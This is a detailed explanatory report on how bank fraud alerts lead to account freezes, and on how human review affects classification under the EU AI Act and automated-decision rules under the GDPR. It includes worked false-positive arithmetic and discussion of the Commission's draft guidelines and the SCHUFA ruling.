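# Human review before an account freeze: its effect on the legal classification and operational risk of automated fraud detection

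## How a fraud alert becomes an account freeze

Banks and payment firms run software that looks for signs of fraud and money laundering in payments, accounts and customers. When a rule or a trained model finds such signs, it raises an alert, which can lead to a freeze, where the firm itself blocks some or all use of the account. A freeze can stop a thief from emptying an account, but it can also leave an honest customer unable to pay the rent. This is one reason some firms have an employee check the alert before acting on it.

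Human review before an account freeze matters legally as well as for the firm's losses, and two bodies of European law treat it differently. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, classifies a system by the purpose for which its provider designed it. Under data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the treatment depends on whether a person really made the decision about the customer. Applying either law requires knowing what an alert triggers and at what point a person becomes involved.

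### From score to alert

In a hypothetical case, someone logged in to a customer's account at a euro-area bank orders a €3,900 transfer at 10:40 p.m. to a payee she has never paid, from a phone the bank has no record of. The customer may have a new phone and owe a builder money, or a thief may have her password.

The bank's model uses what the bank knows about the payment to give it a score, often between 0 and 1. *Banks’ instant payment services largely well implemented*, a 2026 review of nine banks by Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA), recommends that this information include the customer's payment history, the amount, the time of day, the recipient, an unusual location, and the device and its language.

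A score has no effect until the firm sets a threshold. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) uses two thresholds, treating accounts below the lower one as clean and accounts above the higher one as suspect. Instant payments require a similar split, made while the payment waits. In *PixSim* (2026), Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues simulate Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, where each payment passes, waits for a human reviewer, or is blocked automatically.

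Firms choose their thresholds in different ways. In the method from *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), the firm fixes the share of honest payments it will tolerate flagging, and the system recomputes the threshold as traffic shifts. Staff time also limits how many alerts a firm can investigate. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Singapore bank OCBC that scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week for signs of money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Analysts can investigate about 100 of those cases. The bank set its threshold at 0.8 because this best balanced catching mules against raising false alerts, and it also cut the queue to a size the analysts could handle.

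### False positives and precision

Most accounts are not compromised on any given day, so even a low error rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose (all figures are invented) that a bank has 2 million accounts and that criminals compromise 1,000 of them in a day. At a looser threshold, the model catches 80% of the compromised accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. At a stricter threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

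| Invented example, one day | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts caught | 800 | 600 |
| Compromised accounts missed | 200 | 400 |
| Honest accounts flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Alerts in all | about 10,800 | about 1,600 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 7% | 37.5% |

Half a percent sounds like a small error. Applied to 1,999,000 honest accounts, it yields almost 10,000 false positives (alerts on honest customers) against 800 correct alerts. The last row of the table is the precision of the model. If *p* is the share of accounts that criminals have compromised, *r* the share of those that the model catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags, then

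precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at one in 2,000, precision stays low unless *f* is tiny.

The stricter threshold flags about 9,000 fewer honest customers than the looser one but misses another 200 compromised accounts, so the looser one raises about 45 additional false alerts for each additional fraud it catches. Which threshold is better depends on what an alert does. If an alert only sends the case to an analyst, a false one takes a few minutes to review, but if it freezes the account, the looser threshold locks out 10,000 honest customers in a day.

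"False-positive rate" has two meanings in this field, which causes confusion. Statisticians mean *f*, the share of honest accounts that the model flags, which is 0.5% at the looser threshold. Compliance staff often mean the share of alerts that are false, which is about 93% at the same threshold. The two rates also differ widely in the test results in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*. The model raised 1,141 correct alerts and 190 false ones, missed 2,923 frauds and correctly passed 113,854 honest transactions. It therefore flagged 0.167% of the honest transactions, while 14% of its alerts were false. Its precision of 86% is far higher than the invented bank's 7%, mainly because about one transaction in 29 in that test was fraudulent. With the same catch rate and *f* but fraud at one in 2,000, the formula gives a precision of about 8%.

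*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that more than 95% of money-laundering alerts from rule-based monitoring are false. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of alerts in live use at OCBC. Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed from a new model as mules, compared with 61% from the rules it replaced, so 11% of the new alerts and 39% of the old ones were false. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302 at the same time.

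This is a good result, but it was measured against the analysts' own verdicts, which they reached with the model's score and a machine-written explanation in front of them. It also leaves out mules the model never flagged. A bank that sends only its most extreme scores to review will see a high share confirmed, however accurate the model is at lower scores.

### Holds, freezes, closures and reports

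If the €3,900 payment scores above the threshold, the bank's mildest option is to hold that one payment. Brazil's rules, as Zeimarani and colleagues set them out, allow the paying bank 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which the payment goes through if nobody has made a decision. The United Kingdom allows up to four business days. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, explains in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that the firm needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police, who can help it establish whether to pay. The money stays in the customer's account, but she cannot spend it. In the FCA's view, an unusual payment is a reason to enquire but does not by itself justify a delay.

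A freeze restricts more than a hold does. It may block cash withdrawals, card purchases, transfers and bill payments, according to CBS News's *What happens if your bank account is frozen by mistake?* Wages may still arrive, but the customer can't use them. A freeze need not cover the whole account, however. In September 2026, India's central bank proposed that banks freeze only the disputed funds and give the customer 20 days to prove the transaction was legitimate before the matter goes to the police, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). Under such a rule, the customer with the late-night transfer would lose access to only the disputed €3,900 and could still use the rest of the account.

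The bank can also close the account, and it can keep the balance frozen when it does. In *Frozen or stolen?*, Place (2026) reports on a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who says Bank of America closed his business account with about $50,000 locked inside. Eighteen months later he was suing to get the money back.

Reporting a customer to a financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects reports of suspicious transactions, does not block anything by itself. A firm can file a report with or without freezing the account. The customer normally never hears of the report, because the law restricts firms from tipping off the people they report.

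### Fraud detection and money-laundering monitoring

The alert on the €3,900 is a fraud alert, meant to prevent a loss, and there is very little time to act on it. An instant payment in euros must reach the payee within ten seconds. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a design for monitoring such payments, allows 200 milliseconds for the decision, and notes that instant payment removed the settlement lag during which banks could once recall the money. The chances of recovering the money afterwards are poor. Zeimarani and colleagues report that Brazil's official recovery mechanism returned 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims in 2025. They also describe a case from the central bank's training material in which the first mules forwarded the money two to four minutes after it arrived, and R$863,000 passed through four sets of hands in under five hours.

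Anti-money-laundering monitoring serves a different purpose, which is to meet the firm's legal duty to detect and report customers who may be moving criminal proceeds. Its main product is therefore a report, and a freeze is at most a by-product. An analyst who receives an anti-money-laundering alert can close it as harmless, keep watching the customer, or escalate it into a case that may lead to a report (*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 2026). Speed matters much less than it does for fraud. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) treats real-time detection as more or less unnecessary for banks, since the deadline for filing a report can be as long as 60 days.

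This difference in speed largely determines how much a firm loses by waiting for human review. An analyst can usually spend a day on a money-laundering alert before anyone acts on the account, with little loss to the firm. A day-long review of the €3,900 transfer would be pointless unless the payment was held or blocked in the meantime.

The Dutch central bank, DNB, finds in *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026) that AI at banks in the Netherlands adds most value at present in tools that help analysts find and assess documents, without deciding anything about customers. Only a few banks are exploring AI models for the detection itself. Most of the nine banks in the Finnish review, however, can already stop suspicious payments automatically.

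Fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls overlap most obviously in the mule's account. For the victim's bank, the transfer is a fraud to stop, while the receiving bank now holds criminal proceeds. DNB reminds Dutch banks that they must treat transactions connected with fraud as unusual and report them to the financial intelligence unit. The legal tests are still separate. The FCA tells British firms to assess whether they may delay a payment independently of whether they must report it, so one alert can require two decisions on different grounds.

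### Court and sanctions freezes

Some freezes carry out a decision by a court or government rather than act on the bank's own suspicion. A creditor who wins a court judgment may obtain an order against the debtor's account, and a government's sanctions list obliges every bank in its jurisdiction to block the funds of the people on it. Bank staff may still have to check that the account holder is the person named, because people with similar names are sometimes confused, but they do not judge whether the customer deserves the freeze. CBS News advises that a customer whose account is frozen under a creditor's court order may need to file a written objection, sometimes within a short window, whereas an ordinary fraud block calls for identification and an explanation to the bank.

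Official orders can still influence a firm's own alerts. OCBC trained its model partly on customers under police seizure orders, whom it counted as confirmed money mules.

### Where a person can stand

Under review before action, a person decides on the alert before the customer feels any consequence. At OCBC, for example, an analyst reviews every flagged customer before the bank acts. Under review after action, the system freezes the account first and a person checks later. Some firms may check every freeze routinely, and others only when the customer complains. An honest customer only has to wait if review is routine, but if it depends on a complaint, she has to notice the block, reach the right department and argue her case. The customers least able to do that may never have their freezes reviewed.

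Filing a complaint does not guarantee human review either. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with a fraud filter, a simple set of flags that automatically triggered freezes on prepaid card accounts carrying unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The bureau's enforcement page, *Bank of America, N.A.* (2022), adds that the bank relied solely on this filter to investigate the problems cardholders reported in notices of error.

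The hard case is a temporary block pending review. The system stops the payment or the account at once, and a person reviews the alert soon afterwards. An analyst cannot review an alert in ten seconds, so a firm that wants both speed and human judgement will tend to use this arrangement. Supervisors also push firms towards it. The FIN-FSA recommends that banks develop automated blocking of suspicious payments and, in critical situations, of the customer's credentials, and that they employ enough people to handle the cases.

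Such a block fits both descriptions. The bank can maintain that it has decided nothing yet, since the money is staying where it is and the analyst can still release it, but the customer has already felt the consequence. The review comes after the block but before any further action, such as a longer freeze or a closure. The classification matters under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance gives an automated freeze over potential fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant for the customer, and it requires human involvement before the firm applies the decision. The analyst's review meets that timing requirement only if the decision is what she does next, rather than the block itself.

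Much then depends on how long the block lasts and what happens if nobody reviews it. Brazil's hold on an outgoing payment lapses within an hour and the payment settles, so an overloaded review team lets frauds through. If a freeze has no expiry date, the model's output stays in force until someone reads the alert. Mistaken freezes can clear in a day or two, according to CBS News, but reviews can also take weeks. At the invented bank's looser threshold, about 93 of every 100 customers waiting for such a review would be honest.

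## Human review and high-risk status under the EU AI Act

A bank that places an analyst between the alert and the freeze may expect a legal benefit from doing so. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The AI Act puts a system in a higher class the more harm it can do to people.
2. An analyst who checks each alert before a freeze prevents much of that harm.
3. A fraud-detection system with an analyst therefore belongs in a lower class than the same system without one.

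How much harm an analyst prevents depends on how well the review works. The argument fails before that matters, because classifying a system under the Act does not involve measuring the harm it does. High-risk AI systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, and bank software can enter that category only if its purpose appears in Annex III to the Act. The annex names eight broad areas, among them employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and lists a few specific uses within each. The list is exhaustive. (A separate route covers safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices.)

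The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address human review in paragraphs 70 and 71. Under Article 6(2), which gives Annex III its effect, classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in that annex. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect this classification because it cannot change the system's purpose. In paragraph 71, the Commission gives human involvement a small role in a separate exemption under Article 6(3), but warns that a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring human involvement.

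These guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also still a draft. The consultation closed in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, reports that the Commission had not adopted a final version. The Commission has promised one by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. Some of the worked examples may well change, but paragraph 70 is less likely to, because it follows closely from the wording of Article 6(2).

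### Purpose and consequences

A system's intended purpose is the use for which its provider designs and describes it. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds and uses its own fraud model is therefore both the provider and the deployer, the Act's word for the organisation that uses a system.

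The European Commission considers a system's instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documentation together, so a provider cannot determine the system's class through wording alone. If a vendor's terms of service rule out credit decisions but its brochure shows a lender using the score to approve loans, the exclusion does not help. The customer can also change the system's purpose. A bank that buys a fraud score and uses it to set overdraft limits may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. In that case, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) will require the original vendor to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

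An account freeze can take away a customer's bank account and payment services, which the European Commission counts among the essential private services people need to take a full part in society. But no entry in Annex III covers the decision to freeze an account, and the Commission's list of essential financial services matters only where a system assesses creditworthiness. Even a model that locked out thousands of honest customers a day, with no analyst involved, would therefore not be high-risk on those grounds alone.

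The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A fixed rule that staff have written, such as blocking any card used in two countries within an hour, may fall outside the Act, even though the effect on the customer is the same.

Consequences matter earlier, when the list of high-risk uses in Annex III is written or amended. The legislators chose the listed uses because of the risks they saw in them, and Article 7 allows the Commission to add others. When deciding whether to add a use, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how autonomously such systems act and whether a person can override them. The quality of human review at banks would therefore be relevant evidence if the Commission considered adding account freezes, but it is not relevant when a provider classifies a system under the current list.

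### Credit scoring and the fraud exception

Point 5(b) of Annex III is the entry closest to a bank's fraud detection. It covers AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, but it excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Creditworthiness here means a person's ability and willingness to pay their debts.

The exception exists because lenders check for fraud while they assess loans. A tool that spots a forged payslip, for example, affects whether the applicant gets the loan. The European Commission gives the detection of forged or altered documents as the typical case (paragraphs 306 to 308). Fraud detection must be the system's main intended use, as it is when the system mainly looks for patterns and anomalies rather than judging whether someone will repay. Such a system stays outside point 5(b) even if its output later feeds into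 the credit assessment.

Most models that monitor payments do not need the exception, because they do not assess creditworthiness. The model that scored the €3,900 transfer estimated whether the customer had really ordered it, not whether she would repay a loan, so it falls outside point 5(b). Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading, although its wording covers only fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law". The Commission reads the recital more broadly, as clarifying that fraud detection should not be high-risk in general.

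Paragraph 309 excludes anti-money-laundering systems from the fraud exception, on the grounds that other EU legislation regulates this work and that it is not related to financial fraud. These systems are still outside point 5(b) as long as their purpose does not include assessing creditworthiness. Such a system may become high-risk if its provider links it to a credit assessment and intends it to serve both purposes.

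The industry would prefer one exemption covering both fraud detection and money laundering detection. One practical argument for this is that a bank may use the same software and analysts for both. Fraud and money laundering also overlap in mule accounts, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that money laundering is unrelated to financial fraud.

A shared exemption would not change the status of systems that only monitor for money laundering, because they are already outside the high-risk category. It would benefit only firms whose laundering-risk ratings also influence lending, and the Commission has a reason to be cautious about those. A customer can carry such a rating for years because of her occupation or the countries she sends money to. If the rating also lowers her chances of getting a loan, it is partly serving as a credit score.

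### The four conditions of Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, because some systems help with a sensitive decision without materially influencing its outcome. An ordinary payment-fraud model is not on the list, so this exemption is irrelevant to it. The exemption matters to agencies, lenders and police forces, and it is the only provision under which the human role can affect a system's classification.

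To be exempt from high-risk status, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission reads narrowly. There is no general test of whether the system is dangerous, so a provider cannot qualify by showing, for example, that its reviewers catch nearly every mistake.

Condition (a) covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text, sorting them into fixed categories or finding duplicates. A system that ranks or scores material, or labels it as more or less useful, does more than this condition allows.

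Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. A tool that checks a finished decision for contradictions could qualify, but one that produces a substantially different result could not. The condition does not fit alert review, because the model normally assesses the case before the analyst does.

Condition (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. An agency could use such a tool to check whether its staff treated similar cases differently. The tool must work on completed assessments, and must neither replace nor influence them without proper human review. That review re-examines an earlier human judgement, so it differs considerably from an analyst's review of a new alert from a model.

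Firms with human reviewers are most likely to invoke condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The Commission interprets "preparatory" narrowly, so an alert does not qualify merely because an analyst makes the final decision. Indexing, searching and linking records are preparatory because they organise the material without assessing it. If the system produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case, the Commission considers its role decisive.

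A fraud alert is an evaluation of the case. It makes the reviewer suspicious before she opens the file, and it determines which files she opens. OCBC's analysts can investigate only a small fraction of the cases the model scores, so the model effectively settles the outcome for almost everyone before a person sees any of the cases.

Two of the Commission's examples concern a chatbot that helps a case handler decide on someone's public benefits. In the first, the chatbot supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, and the case handler must review them before deciding. The Commission would exempt this chatbot from high-risk status. In the second, the chatbot answers legal questions about the applicant's particular case. This chatbot is high-risk because its answers materially influence the case handler, even though she remains responsible for the decision.

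In the exempted example, the handler's duty to review the facts helps to show that the chatbot's part is small. Human review also matters for a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview, which the Commission would exempt in so far as the case handler took part in the conversation and can check the summary. She can check it only because she heard the applicant herself. An analyst who receives a fraud score usually has no comparable knowledge of her own to check it against.

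Even a system that meets one of the conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as her reliability, behaviour, economic situation or movements. Most fraud models seem to meet this definition, because they compare a customer's current behaviour with her usual behaviour and infer from the difference whether something is wrong.

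A provider could argue that its model assesses payments rather than people. The Commission accepts a similar argument for customs software that rates the risk of a consignment from its contents, route and method of payment. The argument might work for a tool that examines only a document or a device, but it is much harder to make for a model that looks for money mules, because its purpose is to identify which customers are likely to be mules. Tools that monitor the reviewers can also involve profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for unusual recruitment decisions loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

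The provider makes this assessment itself and must document which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation shortened the registration form but still requires registration. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk rules.

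### Five systems classified

The table applies the draft guidelines to five systems that could all produce an alert about the same person. An analyst or official might review each alert before anyone acts on it.

| System | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud model at a bank | Not high-risk | It does not assess creditworthiness, and no other listed use applies |
| Money-laundering monitor at a bank | Not high-risk | It has no link to credit assessment, and the bank is not acting for the police |
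| Fraud score also built for credit assessment | High-risk, unless fraud detection is clearly the main purpose | Point 5(b) |
| Fraud detection at a benefits agency | High-risk | Point 5(a), which has no fraud exception |
| Transaction analysis by police or a financial intelligence unit | High-risk if police use it to profile people; otherwise generally not | Point 6(e) and recital 59 |

The bank's laundering monitor appears to fall outside point 6, on law enforcement, even though the bank reports suspicious customers to the state. Point 6 also covers private firms, but only when they act on behalf of a law enforcement authority. Paragraph 81 of the draft deals with an accounting firm in the same position. The firm detects money laundering to meet its own legal obligation, so it acts on its own behalf and its system stays outside point 6. This could change if the authority delegated part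 of its work to the firm or asked for its support in specific cases.

The guidelines seem to conflict on fraud scores that are also used for credit assessment. Under paragraph 307, a system benefits from the exception if fraud detection is its main purpose. But in paragraph 324, on models that calculate a bank's capital requirements, the European Commission writes that the main purpose is irrelevant and that one listed purpose is enough for high-risk status. The two paragraphs are probably compatible if the exception covers a real fraud score that a lender also happens to consult, but not one also designed to predict repayment. It would help if the final version of the guidelines settled this.

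The Commission treats two modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a loan decision, so a provider would not necessarily avoid high-risk status by splitting the second kind of score into two modules. Human review of the loan decision would not avoid that status either.

The benefits agency is the clearest contrast with the bank. The Commission describes a system that looks for irregularities or signs of fraud in benefit applications and flags some for investigation. A human case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The system is still high-risk, even though this review comes before any finding of fraud. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission includes this system because the flag determines which applications face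 further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

A bank's fraud alert may have much the same effect on a customer's wages. The bank's system is not classified as high-risk because the exception for financial fraud is in point 5(b) and point 5(a) applies to public authorities and those acting for them. This distinction may reasonably seem arbitrary. One justification, which the Commission gives for the category in point 5(a), is that people who depend on benefits are often in a weak position relative to the agency that pays them. This is a good reason to protect claimants, but it does not show that bank customers need less protection.

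Some cases will fall between the two, such as when an agency pays unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards that a bank issues. If the bank screens the cards for theft, it is probably acting for itself. But if the agency has delegated to the bank the job of checking whether claims are genuine, the bank's system may well come under point 5(a).

For police, the relevant entry is usually point 6(e), which covers profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Commission says this does not include detecting suspicious transaction patterns, even if police can later link a transaction to a person. A system falls under point 6(e) when it combines transactions with personal data, builds individual profiles and assesses personal characteristics. The distinction is narrow for financial crime, because investigators can do little with a pattern of transfers until it leads to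 an account holder.

A financial intelligence unit can use similar software without the system being classed as high-risk. Recital 59 excludes these units when they carry out administrative tasks analysing information under EU anti-money-laundering law. Some countries house the unit within the police, but the European Commission looks at what the system is used for rather than the name of the body using it. If investigators began using the unit's tool to single out suspects, it could become high-risk without any change to the software.

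In police work, human judgement can affect whether one of the Act's bans applies. The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. An officer must already have factual grounds for suspicion that do not come from the system, so approving its output would not be enough. A system outside the ban may still be high-risk.

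### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, ensure that it keeps logs, and test its accuracy and security. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies, and firms that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Under the 2026 regulation, they may reuse the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

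Human oversight is therefore a duty that follows from high-risk status. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of checking it;
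- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 14's reference to automation bias is unusual in a statute. It fits alert review well because the article singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. However, the Act requires only that the provider enable the overseer to remain aware of this bias. Nobody has to show that reviewers resist it in practice, for instance by sending them known false alerts and counting how many they reject.

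Article 14 does not generally require human review before a system acts. An agency could in principle let a system suspend payments immediately and have staff check the suspensions afterwards, provided they could oversee the system effectively and reverse its output, though other law might forbid this. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for suspected fraud.

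These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, gives the same date. Legislators moved it mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, has since appeared. Most of the others are still in development, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The new date is fixed, so further delays to the standards will not automatically postpone it.

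According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender could therefore keep using an existing combined fraud and credit score without the new duties until it significantly changes the score's design. Systems intended for public authorities, including the benefits agency's fraud detector, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

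None of these deadlines introduces a human oversight requirement for a bank's ordinary card-fraud model, so Article 14 does not prevent the bank from letting the model freeze accounts without an analyst. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR allows this depends on how the freeze affects the customer and whether a person really decided to impose it.

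## When a freeze is a solely automated decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition, although it is worded as a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. A bank that takes such a decision without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if the customer never objects.

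Article 22 applies to any automated processing, however simple, including staff-written rules that fall outside the AI Act. But the GDPR protects only natural persons, so a sole trader can rely on the article when her bank freezes her business account, but a limited company cannot.

### Decisions and their effects

*Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is one of the more detailed official readings of Article 22. It advises the government on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The advice concerns public bodies and does not bind courts, but the terms it interprets also apply to banks.

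The authority interprets "decision" broadly, to include any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, whatever form it takes. On a narrower reading, a computer could seriously affect someone without making a "decision" in the legal sense, and that person would have no protection. Calling a freeze a precaution or a security measure therefore does not stop it from being a decision.

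A decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human intervention. Meaningful intervention is review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Choosing the model's threshold does not count, because the staff who chose it never considered the individual customer.

The main difficulty is deciding whether a freeze has a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position. A freeze arguably has one, because it suspends the customer's normal right to spend her balance. The bank could argue that its contract always allowed it to block the account on suspicion, so the freeze does not change her rights. This argument would probably not help much, because a similarly significant effect in practice is enough.

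The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens assesses those practical effects using guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree on common interpretations. Under these guidelines, an effect is significant if it can substantially alter someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or, at the extreme, leads to exclusion or discrimination. A freeze that stops a customer from paying rent or buying food seems to meet this standard.

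A hold on a single payment is a less clear case. The Dutch authority considers that having to answer extra questions does not normally affect anyone significantly, and neither does receiving a tax assessment later because an official is checking the return. An hour's hold on the €3,900 transfer looks similar. But the authority, drawing on Amsterdam court judgments about the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola, also considers how a type of decision could affect people, rather than how it affected one person. Some held payments are house deposits due that day. A bank that holds payments for days at a time would find it hard to argue that the delay is only an inconvenience.

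The same approach weakens a bank's argument that Article 22 does not apply because the customer had savings elsewhere and barely noticed the freeze. It also means a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by showing that the freeze protected the customer from a thief, because the article covers decisions with favourable effects too.

### Whether the alert is already the decision

In some cases, a fraud alert may already count as a decision under the GDPR before the account is frozen. This would matter to any firm that produces alerts for others to act on.

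The leading case is C-634/21, which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan.

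The Court disagreed and held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. Producing the score was therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

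The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, the lender would have to explain a calculation it did not understand, and SCHUFA would not have to explain its own calculation to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions.

A vendor of fraud scores could be in much the same position as SCHUFA. Suppose it sells scores to 30 banks, and nearly all of them freeze any account that scores above 0.95. Although the vendor doesn't freeze accounts itself, its scores largely determine who loses access to their money. On the Court's reasoning, the vendor may itself be making automated decisions, in which case it would need its own exception under Article 22.

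The judgment adds less for a bank that builds its own model, because the same company calculates the score and freezes the account. An automatic freeze by that bank is a decision with or without the judgment. The judgment becomes relevant again if an analyst at the bank approves nearly every alert, because a customer could then argue that the bank "draws strongly" on the score and that the analyst adds nothing.

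This argument has some force, but a high approval rate is weak evidence for it. A figure like OCBC's 89% could result from careful analysts with an accurate model or careless analysts with a mediocre one. The Court did not set a percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A regulator would have to find out how the analysts reached their verdicts and whether they could have reached different ones.

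Many alerts only send a case to an analyst. The main question in the Dutch advice was whether Article 22 covers this kind of selection, and lawyers had disagreed about it. According to Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, the state's own lawyer had estimated that automated risk selection probably did fall under the article. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was more permissive. It accepted that selecting a tax return for a manual check is a decision based on profiling, but it did not consider the check itself, or the greater chance that the taxpayer's mistakes will be found, a significant effect.

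A selection rule applies a general assumption to an individual, for example that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes in their tax returns. In the authority's reasoning, the official removes the particular danger of profiling by checking whether the assumption holds for this taxpayer. An official who does not know how the rule works cannot check this, so the authority would treat the outcome as fully automated. A bank analyst who sees a score of 0.93 with no indication of what raised it is in a similar position.

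Selection can still have significant effects of its own. The authority gives several examples:

- an unannounced home visit that follows automatically from the risk score;
- a risk label that the organisation stores for other uses or shares with other bodies before anyone has reviewed it;
- repeated intrusive checks on the same person because of one old selection;
- a substantially higher chance of serious consequences for particular groups, year after year.

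Storing and sharing alerts matter most for banks. If a bank automatically enters each alert in a database that other banks consult, those banks may refuse to open an account for a customer even though no analyst has looked at her case and the original bank has frozen nothing. On the Dutch authority's reasoning, sharing the alert is likely to have a significant effect, and a public body would need a specific law to permit it. Repeated holds could also have a significant effect, even if each one is trivial, as when an honest customer sends money abroad every month and triggers the same hold twelve times a year.

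Little is known about how reliably organisations keep selection separate from its consequences. Drouen and colleagues surveyed Dutch public bodies and held group interviews with eleven of them. The interviews suggested that Article 22 did not apply to the tools described. Many organisations believed that being selected had no effect on how staff then handled a file. The researchers did not test this belief by observing the tools in use, and some organisations were still compiling a list of their tools. The researchers also could not rule out that older tools kept selecting the same people.

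### Blocking first and reviewing later

Human review takes a freeze outside Article 22 only if it happens before the account is frozen, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens places the reviewer between the automated outcome and its consequences.

A temporary block pending review still seems to be a solely automated decision, even if the bank regards the analyst's later decision as the real one. In the tax case, the Dutch authority treated the selection and the later assessment as separate decisions and judged each by its own effects. If the same approach applies to banks, a bank that automatically blocks an account on Friday night and has an analyst confirm the block on Monday morning has taken two decisions. The first kept the customer from her money all weekend with no human involvement, and the analyst's confirmation does not change that.

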